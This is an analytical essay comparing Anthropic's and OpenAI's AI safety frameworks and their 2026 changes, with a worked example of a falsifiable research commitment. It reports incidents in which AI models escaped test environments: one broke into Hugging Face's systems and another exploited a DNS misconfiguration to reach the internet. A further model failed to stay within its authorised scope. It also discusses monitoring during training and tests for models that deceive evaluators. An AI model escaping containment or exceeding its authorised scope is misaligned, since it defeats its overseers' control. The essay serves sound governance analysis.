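In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed lapses in following its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one domain to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, it extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Companies rarely publish such lapses, and the disclosure lets readers see that Anthropic loosened two of the rules it had missed.

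In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being certain that a model had crossed the threshold, in line with the buffer that the Carnegie primer recommends. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists: the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own.

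Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company might make the world less safe by pausing alone, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that ambiguous test results had given it a weak case for asking others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might find the highest levels of protection impossible to achieve. On the last point, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

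Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. This deserves some credit, since people can notice an abandoned promise more easily than one that a company has quietly redefined to require little.

However, Anthropic concedes that the situation its main argument describes, in which a lone pause makes things worse, "has not yet arisen". On 10 February, it had already written that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident about this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the main risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's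 sabotage risk even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He writes that the safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they forced the company to keep its word even when that was against its interests, or admit that it had not. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety but also judges whether the argument is strong, and he argues that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. He also objects that nothing in the policy now prevents Anthropic from releasing an unsafe model, and that the company no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause.

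According to thezvi, Karnofsky thinks version 3.0 preserves the policy's main purposes, which were to push the company to build safeguards, try out practices, and create agreement about the risks. Their disagreement is partly about what the policy was for. If it was mainly meant to organise work inside Anthropic, public goals may do this nearly as well as binding ones. But employees, customers or legislators who trusted the company because it had promised to pause have lost that promise, however good the company's internal work is.

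The new version does contain some commitments, so Thezvi overstates the case when he says it has none. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if a comparison with the risks from other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. These commitments are procedural, though, and a company can keep them all and still release a dangerous model.

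Anthropic may well be right that it cannot succeed alone, but it writes that it already recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be impossible for one company. It says it hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed. It could have written down in 2023 what it would do if they were not. People would then have known that the pledge depended on government help, and in 2026 they could have argued about whether that condition had failed.

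### When Anthropic would still delay

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it either shows that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

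Neither commitment applies in the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model and expects a rival with poor safeguards to match it in three months. The first commitment wouldn't apply because Anthropic's lead isn't clear enough, and the second wouldn't apply because the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic states in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it would be free to go ahead.

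Both commitments also depend on Anthropic's definition of "highly capable", which has changed since February. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

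Doubling the speed means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which gives a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the threshold requires about an 81-fold improvement in one year.

The July revision specifies how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress is normally 10 points a year. A chip shortage would cut it to 5, but AI tools bring it back to 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate gives less reason to expect it.

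This is a reasonable response to concerns about runaway progress. But the policy also recommends stronger protections at this threshold because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the company's own safety assessments. AI systems could be doing that much of the research in the example, even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely, and it had already clarified the definition once in April.

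The definition may soon matter a great deal. Business Standard reported after the end of November that METR had found Anthropic's systems improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI assistance. This resembles the threshold but doesn't clearly meet it, because METR compared the rate with the previous year's, when AI may already have been contributing, and well-defined tasks are only part of what Anthropic means by progress. People could therefore disagree about whether the finding shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, and under the policy Anthropic decides.

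Some changes in 2026 strengthened outside oversight. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits important information. In July, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete report from nearly all staff to at least 200, partly because some of the information was sensitive.

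### OpenAI's framework and its clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, adopted in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and limited development or deployment according to a model's level of risk. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced severe harm to "many individuals" with thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also removed the two lowest levels of risk, which OpenAI said it had not used in practice, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no real precedent.

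The second version of OpenAI's framework dropped the threshold for persuasion, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems persuasion causes need solutions from society as a whole. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior and product use. It also moved nuclear risks and a model's ability to survive and copy itself into a category for further research, where no threshold requires OpenAI to act.

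Under OpenAI's revised framework, no level of persuasiveness triggers safeguards any longer. Karnofsky had included persuasion among his six candidates four months before OpenAI's decision, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework in September 2025. OpenAI's criteria were fairly clear, which makes the decision easier to criticise.

The second version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

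This is better than an unplanned retreat because everyone can read the conditions beforehand. It also makes a simple race to the bottom less likely. Suppose three developers protect similar models to levels of 9, 6 and 3 on some agreed scale. If all three had such a clause and the other conditions held, the first two could drop to just above 3, but the third could not use the clause because no developer has weaker protections. The least careful developer would therefore set the standard for the others. OpenAI would also be judging for itself whether the overall risk had increased, while under pressure from a competitor.

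The framework is strictest about Critical capabilities. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Outsiders therefore could not know which safeguards would be enough to end a halt. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

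### What stopped work at OpenAI in 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, because the model was so good at coding and hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a preliminary assessment, not a formal classification. OpenAI still paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before release.

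The clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold changing what a company did came when OpenAI stopped some work on a suspicion, before it had proof. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Work that already met the requirements could continue, so this was much less than a halt to development.

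OpenAI was also under pressure because, in July, an unreleased model other than Astra had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds don't protect against this kind of mistake, because they work only if the developer realises how capable its model is.

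On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It also required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds.

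OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would update the framework before a model reached Critical, so the rewrite did not break a promise. But because OpenAI had left the most important rule until last, it had to decide how much protection a Critical model needs while it had one nearly ready to sell. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, about four weeks after first saying that it could not rule that level out. This satisfied the 2025 text only if the August requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which was for OpenAI to decide.

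The September halt was OpenAI's response to something a model had done, and no capability threshold required it. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Business Standard adds that OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively. Responses to incidents are harder to specify in advance because nobody knows exactly what will go wrong.

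OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The reported failure concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capability, so it is closer to the evidence that a claim about a paradigm would need. A revision tripwire could require a developer to lower its confidence that the paradigm becomes easier to control if a more capable version of a model fails tests that the earlier version passed. OpenAI sensibly delayed the product, but it had made no commitment about how such a failure would change its broader beliefs.

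In the November document, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Models train without live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it gains access to more systems. OpenAI also uses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures cover behaviour during training much better than the 2025 framework did, and they give reviewers more chances to stop a model. The reviewers are still mostly OpenAI's own, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

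### The steps of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Business Standard describes the waiting period as an experiment.

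| Step in 2026 | Main cause | Role of a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Possible Critical cyber capability | Direct |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face breach | Partial |
| OpenAI halts training for 11 days (September) | A model reached the internet | None |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet safety standards | None known |
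| Anthropic delays training (November) | The company's own judgement | None |

The longest delay with a stated length therefore came from a company that had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. This is evidence for Anthropic's view that it doesn't need a binding rule to act carefully. But nobody could have relied on the delay before Amodei announced it, or objected if he had chosen otherwise. A voluntary delay is also weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

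The 14-day wait is more like a rule, since Anthropic has said in advance when it applies. To check compliance, outsiders would still need to know which models Anthropic thinks advance the frontier and when each one finished training. The wait also ends after 14 days whether or not Anthropic has learned anything about the model, whereas a threshold requires evidence before work continues.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required at each threshold. They suggested using evaluations and monitorability to decide when safeguards are needed, and asked for common industry standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. Monitorability is an interesting choice because OpenAI's own results showed that Astra was harder to monitor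 than its predecessor. A shared limit on monitorability could be a useful tripwire, but it would need a numerical threshold, and the proposal still has to be turned into workable standards. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far a system can exceed human ability before restrictions should apply.

### What the law adds

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes part of an amendment rule law, but the developer is still free to make the change. Anthropic publishes its changes and reasons voluntarily,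 so such a duty would matter more for a company that would otherwise not disclose them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders more to inspect. Signatories must report to the AI Office by the time a model reaches the market, and according to TNW, they must cover evaluations, safeguards and reports from external evaluators. Each report must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples may be enough to show that a test was badly designed, but they will usually miss a rare failure. If a model deceives its testers in 3 per cent of trials, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the five samples shows it.

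Legal requirements can also keep a company assessing a risk after it has removed that risk from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. This overlaps heavily with the persuasion category, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.

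But the two documents serve different purposes. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may therefore be able to weaken a voluntary promise and still meet its legal duties, particularly if the promise appears only in the voluntary document.

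Anthropic's policy also promises that, about once a year, a third party will review whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic commissions the review, which will not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

Legal enforcement can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Thezvi wondered whether Anthropic was trying to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act when it called its new targets "public goals" instead of commitments. He offered no evidence for this, but a company that can be penalised for breaking its own published rules does have a reason to publish weaker ones, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for those rules.

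## Writing a commitment for one paradigm: a worked example

AI companies wrote their own capability thresholds, judged whether their own models had crossed them, and changed the terms along the way. A research group with nothing to sell can be stricter. Suppose a laboratory called Northgate builds predictors that learn without outcome rewards. An outcome reward is any training signal that depends on what happens after the model answers, such as whether a task succeeded or a user was pleased. Northgate believes that its predictors mislead users less often than equally capable agents do. In January 2027 it writes down what would make it less confident. Northgate and everything in its commitment, including the numbers, are invented.

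| Field | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Predictors trained without outcome rewards mislead users at most half as often as equally capable agents |
| Instance of the paradigm | Any model for which no training signal, and no choice between saved versions, depended on the effects of its answers |
| Comparison system | An agent trained with outcome rewards from the same starting network, scoring within 3 points of the predictor on 1,000 fixed questions |
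| Capability range | Scores from 40 to 80 per cent on those questions; Northgate must test a predictor that scores at least 55 by 31 July 2027 |
| Measure | The predictor's share of the first 90 misleading answers that the two systems give on the same scenarios |
| Limit | 38 or more of the 90, and 38 or more again on new scenarios |
| Dates | One check a month, from February 2027 to January 2028 |
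| Confidence | 70 per cent now; 86 after a complete year without a crossing; 64 after an incomplete year; 19 after a crossing |
| Action | After a crossing, Northgate stops citing the safety advantage and trains no larger predictor until it has published an explanation and tested it |
| Adjudicator | A university team that Northgate and a named critic choose together and pay in advance |
| Amendment rule | Changes apply only to later checks, and the team scores the original version until the end |

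### What the test compares

Northgate claims "at most half as often", not just "less often", so a predictor only slightly better than the agent would count against the claim.

The definition of a predictor does not require honesty, so a model that misleads people can still qualify. Before each check, an auditor reads the training code and records to confirm that the model meets the definition. The agent starts from the same network as the predictor, so Northgate cannot blame the result on a difference in size or early training data. Northgate might still be tempted to build an unusually bad agent, so the adjudicator chooses which saved version to use based only on its score on the 1,000 questions, before anyone knows how often it misleads people.

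An answer is misleading if it steers the user towards a false conclusion even though the system answered the same question correctly in a separate, neutral conversation. For example, a user hopes that a changing mole is harmless, and the system reassures them despite having listed the warning signs correctly elsewhere. If the system doesn't know the warning signs, its answer is mistaken rather than misleading. The scenarios should come from real users' questions where possible. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, prompts in two widely used safety tests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' questions.

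Northgate also has to decide how to handle a system's refusals to answer. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* has researchers state this rule in advance, because they could otherwise exclude, retry or count refusals depending on which gives the better result. They also state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and, if an AI model does the scoring, that model's version and instructions. Northgate counts a refusal as not misleading. A predictor could therefore pass by refusing to answer, so the check does not count as complete if the predictor's refusal rate is more than five percentage points above the agent's.

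A low count may also mean that the scorers are missing misleading answers. Before each check, they therefore score a model that Northgate has trained to mislead, and they must catch at least 90 per cent of its misleading answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends this kind of control and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests detect them.

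### How many clean runs a low limit needs

Northgate first considered a simpler claim, that its predictors mislead users in fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5 per cent chance of a clean result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact numbers for AI tests: 29 runs without a failure to show a rate below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

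To be likely to pass such a test, a system has to be much better than the limit. A predictor that misleads users in 0.05 per cent of conversations meets the claim, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to mislead users in no more than about 1 in 58,000 conversations. Northgate could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 runs to support the same limit.

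Even when a test finds no errors, whether the result passes depends on the tolerance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation method on 20 components and found no false detections. With so few components, the true rate could still have been as high as 13.9 per cent. The result passed because the tolerance had been set beforehand at 20 per cent. It would have failed with a tolerance of 10 per cent.

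The runs also have to be independent. Suppose Northgate writes 120 templates and makes 25 versions of each, for 3,000 prompts. If answers within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The correction is approximate, but ignoring it makes the test look stronger than it is.

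Published results can be hard to convert into independent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero rates from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither number can be used directly as *n* in the formula.

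Northgate gave up the 0.1 per cent limit mainly because its claim is about how predictors compare with agents. If agents mislead people in 0.02 per cent of conversations, a predictor that does so in 0.08 per cent would meet the limit while misleading people four times as often. Comparisons need large samples too. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes about 3,700 prompts for each system, and even then the test would miss the fall one time in five.

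### Keeping false alarms rare over a year of checks

In each check, the adjudicator gives both systems the same scenarios until they have misled users 90 times between them. The predictor should account for about 30 of the 90 if it misleads users half as often as the agent, and about 45 if it misleads them just as often. Northgate doesn't have to guess the rates beforehand, because the check runs until the count reaches 90. If the agent misleads users in 2 per cent of scenarios and the predictor in 1 per cent, a check takes about 3,000 scenarios.

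With a limit of 38, a predictor that really is twice as good as the agent would cross it by bad luck in about 5 per cent of checks. That is acceptable for one check, but Northgate plans twelve. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent checks is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

Northgate would then have nearly an even chance of withdrawing a true claim within the year. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, Northgate must limit the false-alarm rate of each check to 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or about 0.43 per cent.

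| Rule for each monthly check | False alarms per check | Chance of a false alarm in the year | Chance per check of catching a predictor no better than the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 90 | 4.9% | 45% | 94% |
| 43 of 90 | 0.3% | 4% | 70% |
| 38 of 90, then 38 of 90 again | 0.2% | 3% | 89% |

Raising the limit to 43 would solve the problem, but the test would then miss a bad predictor 30 per cent of the time. Repeating the check after a first crossing works better, because Northgate runs extra scenarios only when there is some doubt. In a good year it would rarely need them. The repeat must use new scenarios, and Northgate must always run it, whatever it thinks of the first result. The repeat protects only against bad luck. If the scorers misunderstand a type of answer, they will probably misunderstand it again.

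### How clinical trials deal with repeated looks

Medical researchers have long dealt with repeated checks, because they look at a trial's results while patients are still joining. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 33 trials had analysed the results before the end, but 22 of the 38 organisers who answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

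If the organisers test the accumulating data at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of a false positive rises to 8 per cent with two looks, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten. The risk grows more slowly than with independent tests, because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. But it keeps growing with each look, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* puts it at 100 per cent for an unlimited number of looks.

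Pocock proposed choosing the number of looks in advance and applying a stricter significance level at each one. For ten looks the level is 1.06 per cent, and for fifteen it is 0.86 per cent. To illustrate this, he took data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and imagined five planned looks, each at a level of 1.58 per cent. At the last look, the difference between the treatments would have been significant at the ordinary 5 per cent level but not at the stricter one. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

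Later methods distribute the risk unevenly across looks. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three well-known sets of limits for five looks. Pocock's limit is the same at every look. The Peto limits require a p-value below 0.1 per cent at the first four looks and below 5 per cent at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming limits start very strict and gradually relax to about 4 per cent. Strict early limits make sense because results from small samples fluctuate a lot.

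A Brazilian trial of clot removal after a stroke used similar limits. The researchers planned to include 690 patients and to check the results when a quarter, half and three-quarters of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first check, the result (*p* = 0.004) was well below the limit of 0.0125, and they stopped recruiting. Trials can also stop because success has become unlikely. A study of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke stopped after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients, when 20.5 per cent had done well on the intensive treatment and 21.6 per cent on the standard one.

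Northgate could use these methods if it tested one predictor all year and added each month's answers to the same total. But it tests a new predictor on new scenarios each month, so it needs the stricter correction for independent checks. A laboratory that does not want to fix the number of checks can use an *anytime-valid* bound, which holds no matter when the testers stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates one for the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen.

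In clinical trials, an outside board usually reviews the early results and advises whether to stop. Ciolino and colleagues think the statistical limits for stopping should generally not be binding, because the board must also consider everything else it knows about the trial. This is sensible when stopping early could leave doctors without a clear answer. Lowering a stated confidence is much easier to reverse than stopping a trial, so Northgate makes that step automatic. The adjudicator's judgement matters more in deciding whether the later explanation is good enough for training to resume.

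Pocock also recommended keeping early results partly secret, because investigators may behave differently once they have seen a promising difference. Secrecy is also useful here because Northgate, if it saw its score every month, would naturally keep whichever training changes had improved it. The adjudicator therefore tells Northgate only whether a crossing has occurred and whether the check was complete, and publishes all the counts at the end of the year.

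### Stated confidence and what happens after a crossing

Northgate calculates its revised confidence from its own estimates of how likely each result is. The likelihood ratio for a crossing, for instance, is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1.

| Result of the year | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten complete checks, no crossing | 80% | 30% | 86% |
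| Fewer than ten complete checks, or no predictor scoring 55 by the deadline | 15% | 20% | 64% |
| Crossing | 5% | 50% | 19% |

The 5 per cent chance of a crossing when the claim is true consists of the 3 per cent risk of bad luck and a little more for a faulty test. The monthly check usually catches a predictor that is no better than the agent, but the chance of a clean year when the claim is false is still 30 per cent. This is because the claim covers predictors that score up to 80 per cent, and Northgate may test none above 55 per cent. Its predictors could do well all year and the claim could still fail later.

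After a crossing, Northgate has to stop using the claim to raise money, because that is when other people would rely on it. It also has to stop training larger predictors, but it can continue to study the ones it has. Requiring it to close the whole programme would be a mistake, because Northgate would then have a strong reason to dispute the result, and a 19 per cent chance that the claim is true may still be worth some research.

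Northgate has an outside adjudicator run the checks because a second party's measurements often differ from the developer's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results and found that 98.2 per cent of the pairs of models and tests had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different settings can produce such differences without any dishonesty, but a developer running its own checks could choose the settings that favour it. Paying the adjudicator in advance means it keeps its fee even if the result is bad, although it might still hope for another contract the following year.

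### Clauses that block the usual escapes

The easiest way for Northgate to dismiss a crossing would be to say that the model was not a proper predictor. But the auditor has already confirmed that it was, and Northgate signs that statement before the check begins. If someone later finds an outcome reward hidden in the training code, Northgate can correct the code for the next model, but the crossing still counts. This rule is harsh in the rare case where the auditor made an honest mistake, but without it Northgate would search the code carefully after bad results and hardly at all after good ones.

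Northgate might instead dispute the measure, perhaps by arguing that scorers counted tactful answers as misleading. The commitment therefore includes the scoring instructions and 50 scored examples, some of them borderline cases of tact. Northgate can publish a second score under instructions it prefers, but that score cannot replace the first.

Blaming the implementation is harder to rule out, because new systems do have bugs. After a crossing, Northgate has 14 days to name the fault and predict how many of the 90 misleading answers a repaired predictor will give. The adjudicator then tests the repaired predictor once. If it gives 37 or fewer, Northgate can resume training and begin its next commitment with a higher confidence, but the crossing stays on the record. A repaired predictor that is no better than the agent would pass by luck about 6 per cent of the time. Three attempts would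 raise its chance of passing at least once to about 16 per cent, so Northgate gets only one.

The least noticeable way for Northgate to escape the commitment is never to build a predictor capable enough to test the claim. It could spend years reporting good results from a small prototype and promising the important test for the next version. Under the commitment, Northgate lowers its confidence to 64 per cent if it has no predictor scoring at least 55 by 31 July. The reduction is small because delays have many innocent causes, but confidence still falls because trouble with the predictor is another possible cause. More importantly, Northgate has to announce that it has not tested its claim.

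### Changing the commitment during the year

Northgate deposits the commitment in a public registry that records the date and prevents later editing. The adjudicator holds the private scenarios, the scoring program and a copy of each tested model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* warns that a company can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the adjudicator also keeps every prompt and answer. If Northgate later publishes a model report, it can include the commitment under the falsification conditions item in McCaslin and colleagues' standard.

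Northgate can foresee some changes. For example, both systems may mislead people so rarely that the count does not reach 90 within 10,000 scenarios. Under the commitment, the adjudicator will then switch to a harder set, which it already holds. The same preregistration template allows staged decisions like this if researchers write the rule for each one beforehand. One of its examples is switching to harder questions if a model gets more than 90 per cent right in a pilot.

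Northgate could change its timetable using a method from clinical trials. Researchers can fix a *spending function*, which sets how much of the total 5 per cent risk they may use by each stage. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that they can then change the number and timing of their looks at the data, as long as they specified the function before the trial started. Northgate could add a thirteenth check this way, but only by making the remaining checks stricter.

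Northgate publishes any unforeseen change with its reasons, and the change applies only to later checks. The adjudicator also keeps scoring the original version. Suppose Northgate discovers in June that many scenarios are confusing and replaces them from July. If the predictor crosses the limit on the old scenarios in September but not on the new ones, the confidence still falls to 19 per cent. Northgate can publish both results and argue that the new scenarios are better.

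An amendment can therefore add a new way for the claim to fail with immediate effect, but removing one must wait until the year ends. Extra tests do bring extra false alarms. Adding a second measure with the same repeat rule for the last six months would raise the chance of a false alarm during the year from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent.

### What the commitment costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of work. At 3,000 scenarios a month, the two systems give 72,000 answers in a year. If two people each spent a minute on every answer, they would need 2,400 hours between them. An AI scorer could do most of the reading, with people checking everything it flags and a random sample of the rest, but Northgate would have to show that the scorer misses very little.

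False alarms are still possible, and one is more likely across a whole field. If twenty laboratories made commitments like this one and all their claims were true, the chance that at least one crossed its limit within a year would still be about 43 per cent. Journalists and funders would have to treat a single crossing as a reason for lower confidence, not as proof that the laboratory was wrong. If they punish every crossing, few laboratories will make commitments.

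A laboratory may also improve its score without making its models more honest. Northgate could train its predictor on scenarios like the adjudicator's, or the predictor's answers could become so vague that none quite misleads anyone. Keeping the scenarios private helps with the first problem, but to catch the second, people have to read a sample of ordinary answers and judge whether they were useful.

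Laboratories may also choose limits that they are almost certain to meet. Northgate could have promised to lower its confidence only if the predictor gave at least 60 of the 90 misleading answers. Although this limit is precise, a predictor no better than the agent would reach it only about once in a thousand checks. Anyone who publishes a limit should therefore also publish the chance that it would catch a failure. For Northgate's actual rule, that chance is 89 per cent per check.

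The rules can also get in the way of learning. If Northgate finds a much better measure in March, it still has to pay for the old one until the following January, and crossing the old measure's threshold will damage Northgate even if nobody believes in that measure any more. This is a good reason to keep commitments short. A year is long enough to test several predictors and probably short enough that the measure will not become useless. Early exploratory work, where researchers do not yet know what to measure, may not suit a commitment.

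### Counting how often people end their own claims

If many groups made such commitments, one could ask how often they kept them. In *How a Prediction Dies* (November 2026), Lei and Lei propose a *voluntary self-refutation rate*, which is the number of claims that their own authors end under a registered clause, divided by all the claims that end in the same period. They would calculate it separately for small and large stakes, and they expect it to fall as authors have more to lose.

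Their evidence is a single case from AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents build on one another's contributions in six subject areas and register claims about the resulting patterns. One agent noticed that five of the first nine links between subject areas came from the same line of contributions, and claimed that this majority would last. The first version did not define a link, the line of contributions or the data that would settle the claim. Challenges from other agents led to three revisions over three days. The fourth version set a threshold of 50 per cent, to apply once there were at least 20 links, and required the author to refute the claim automatically if there were still fewer than 20 by 25 November.

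On 25 October, only 9 of 79 links, or 11.4 per cent, came from that line. The author published a refutation and gave up the stake in the claim. The platform had no way to mark a claim as refuted, so the author had to label it "not submitted".

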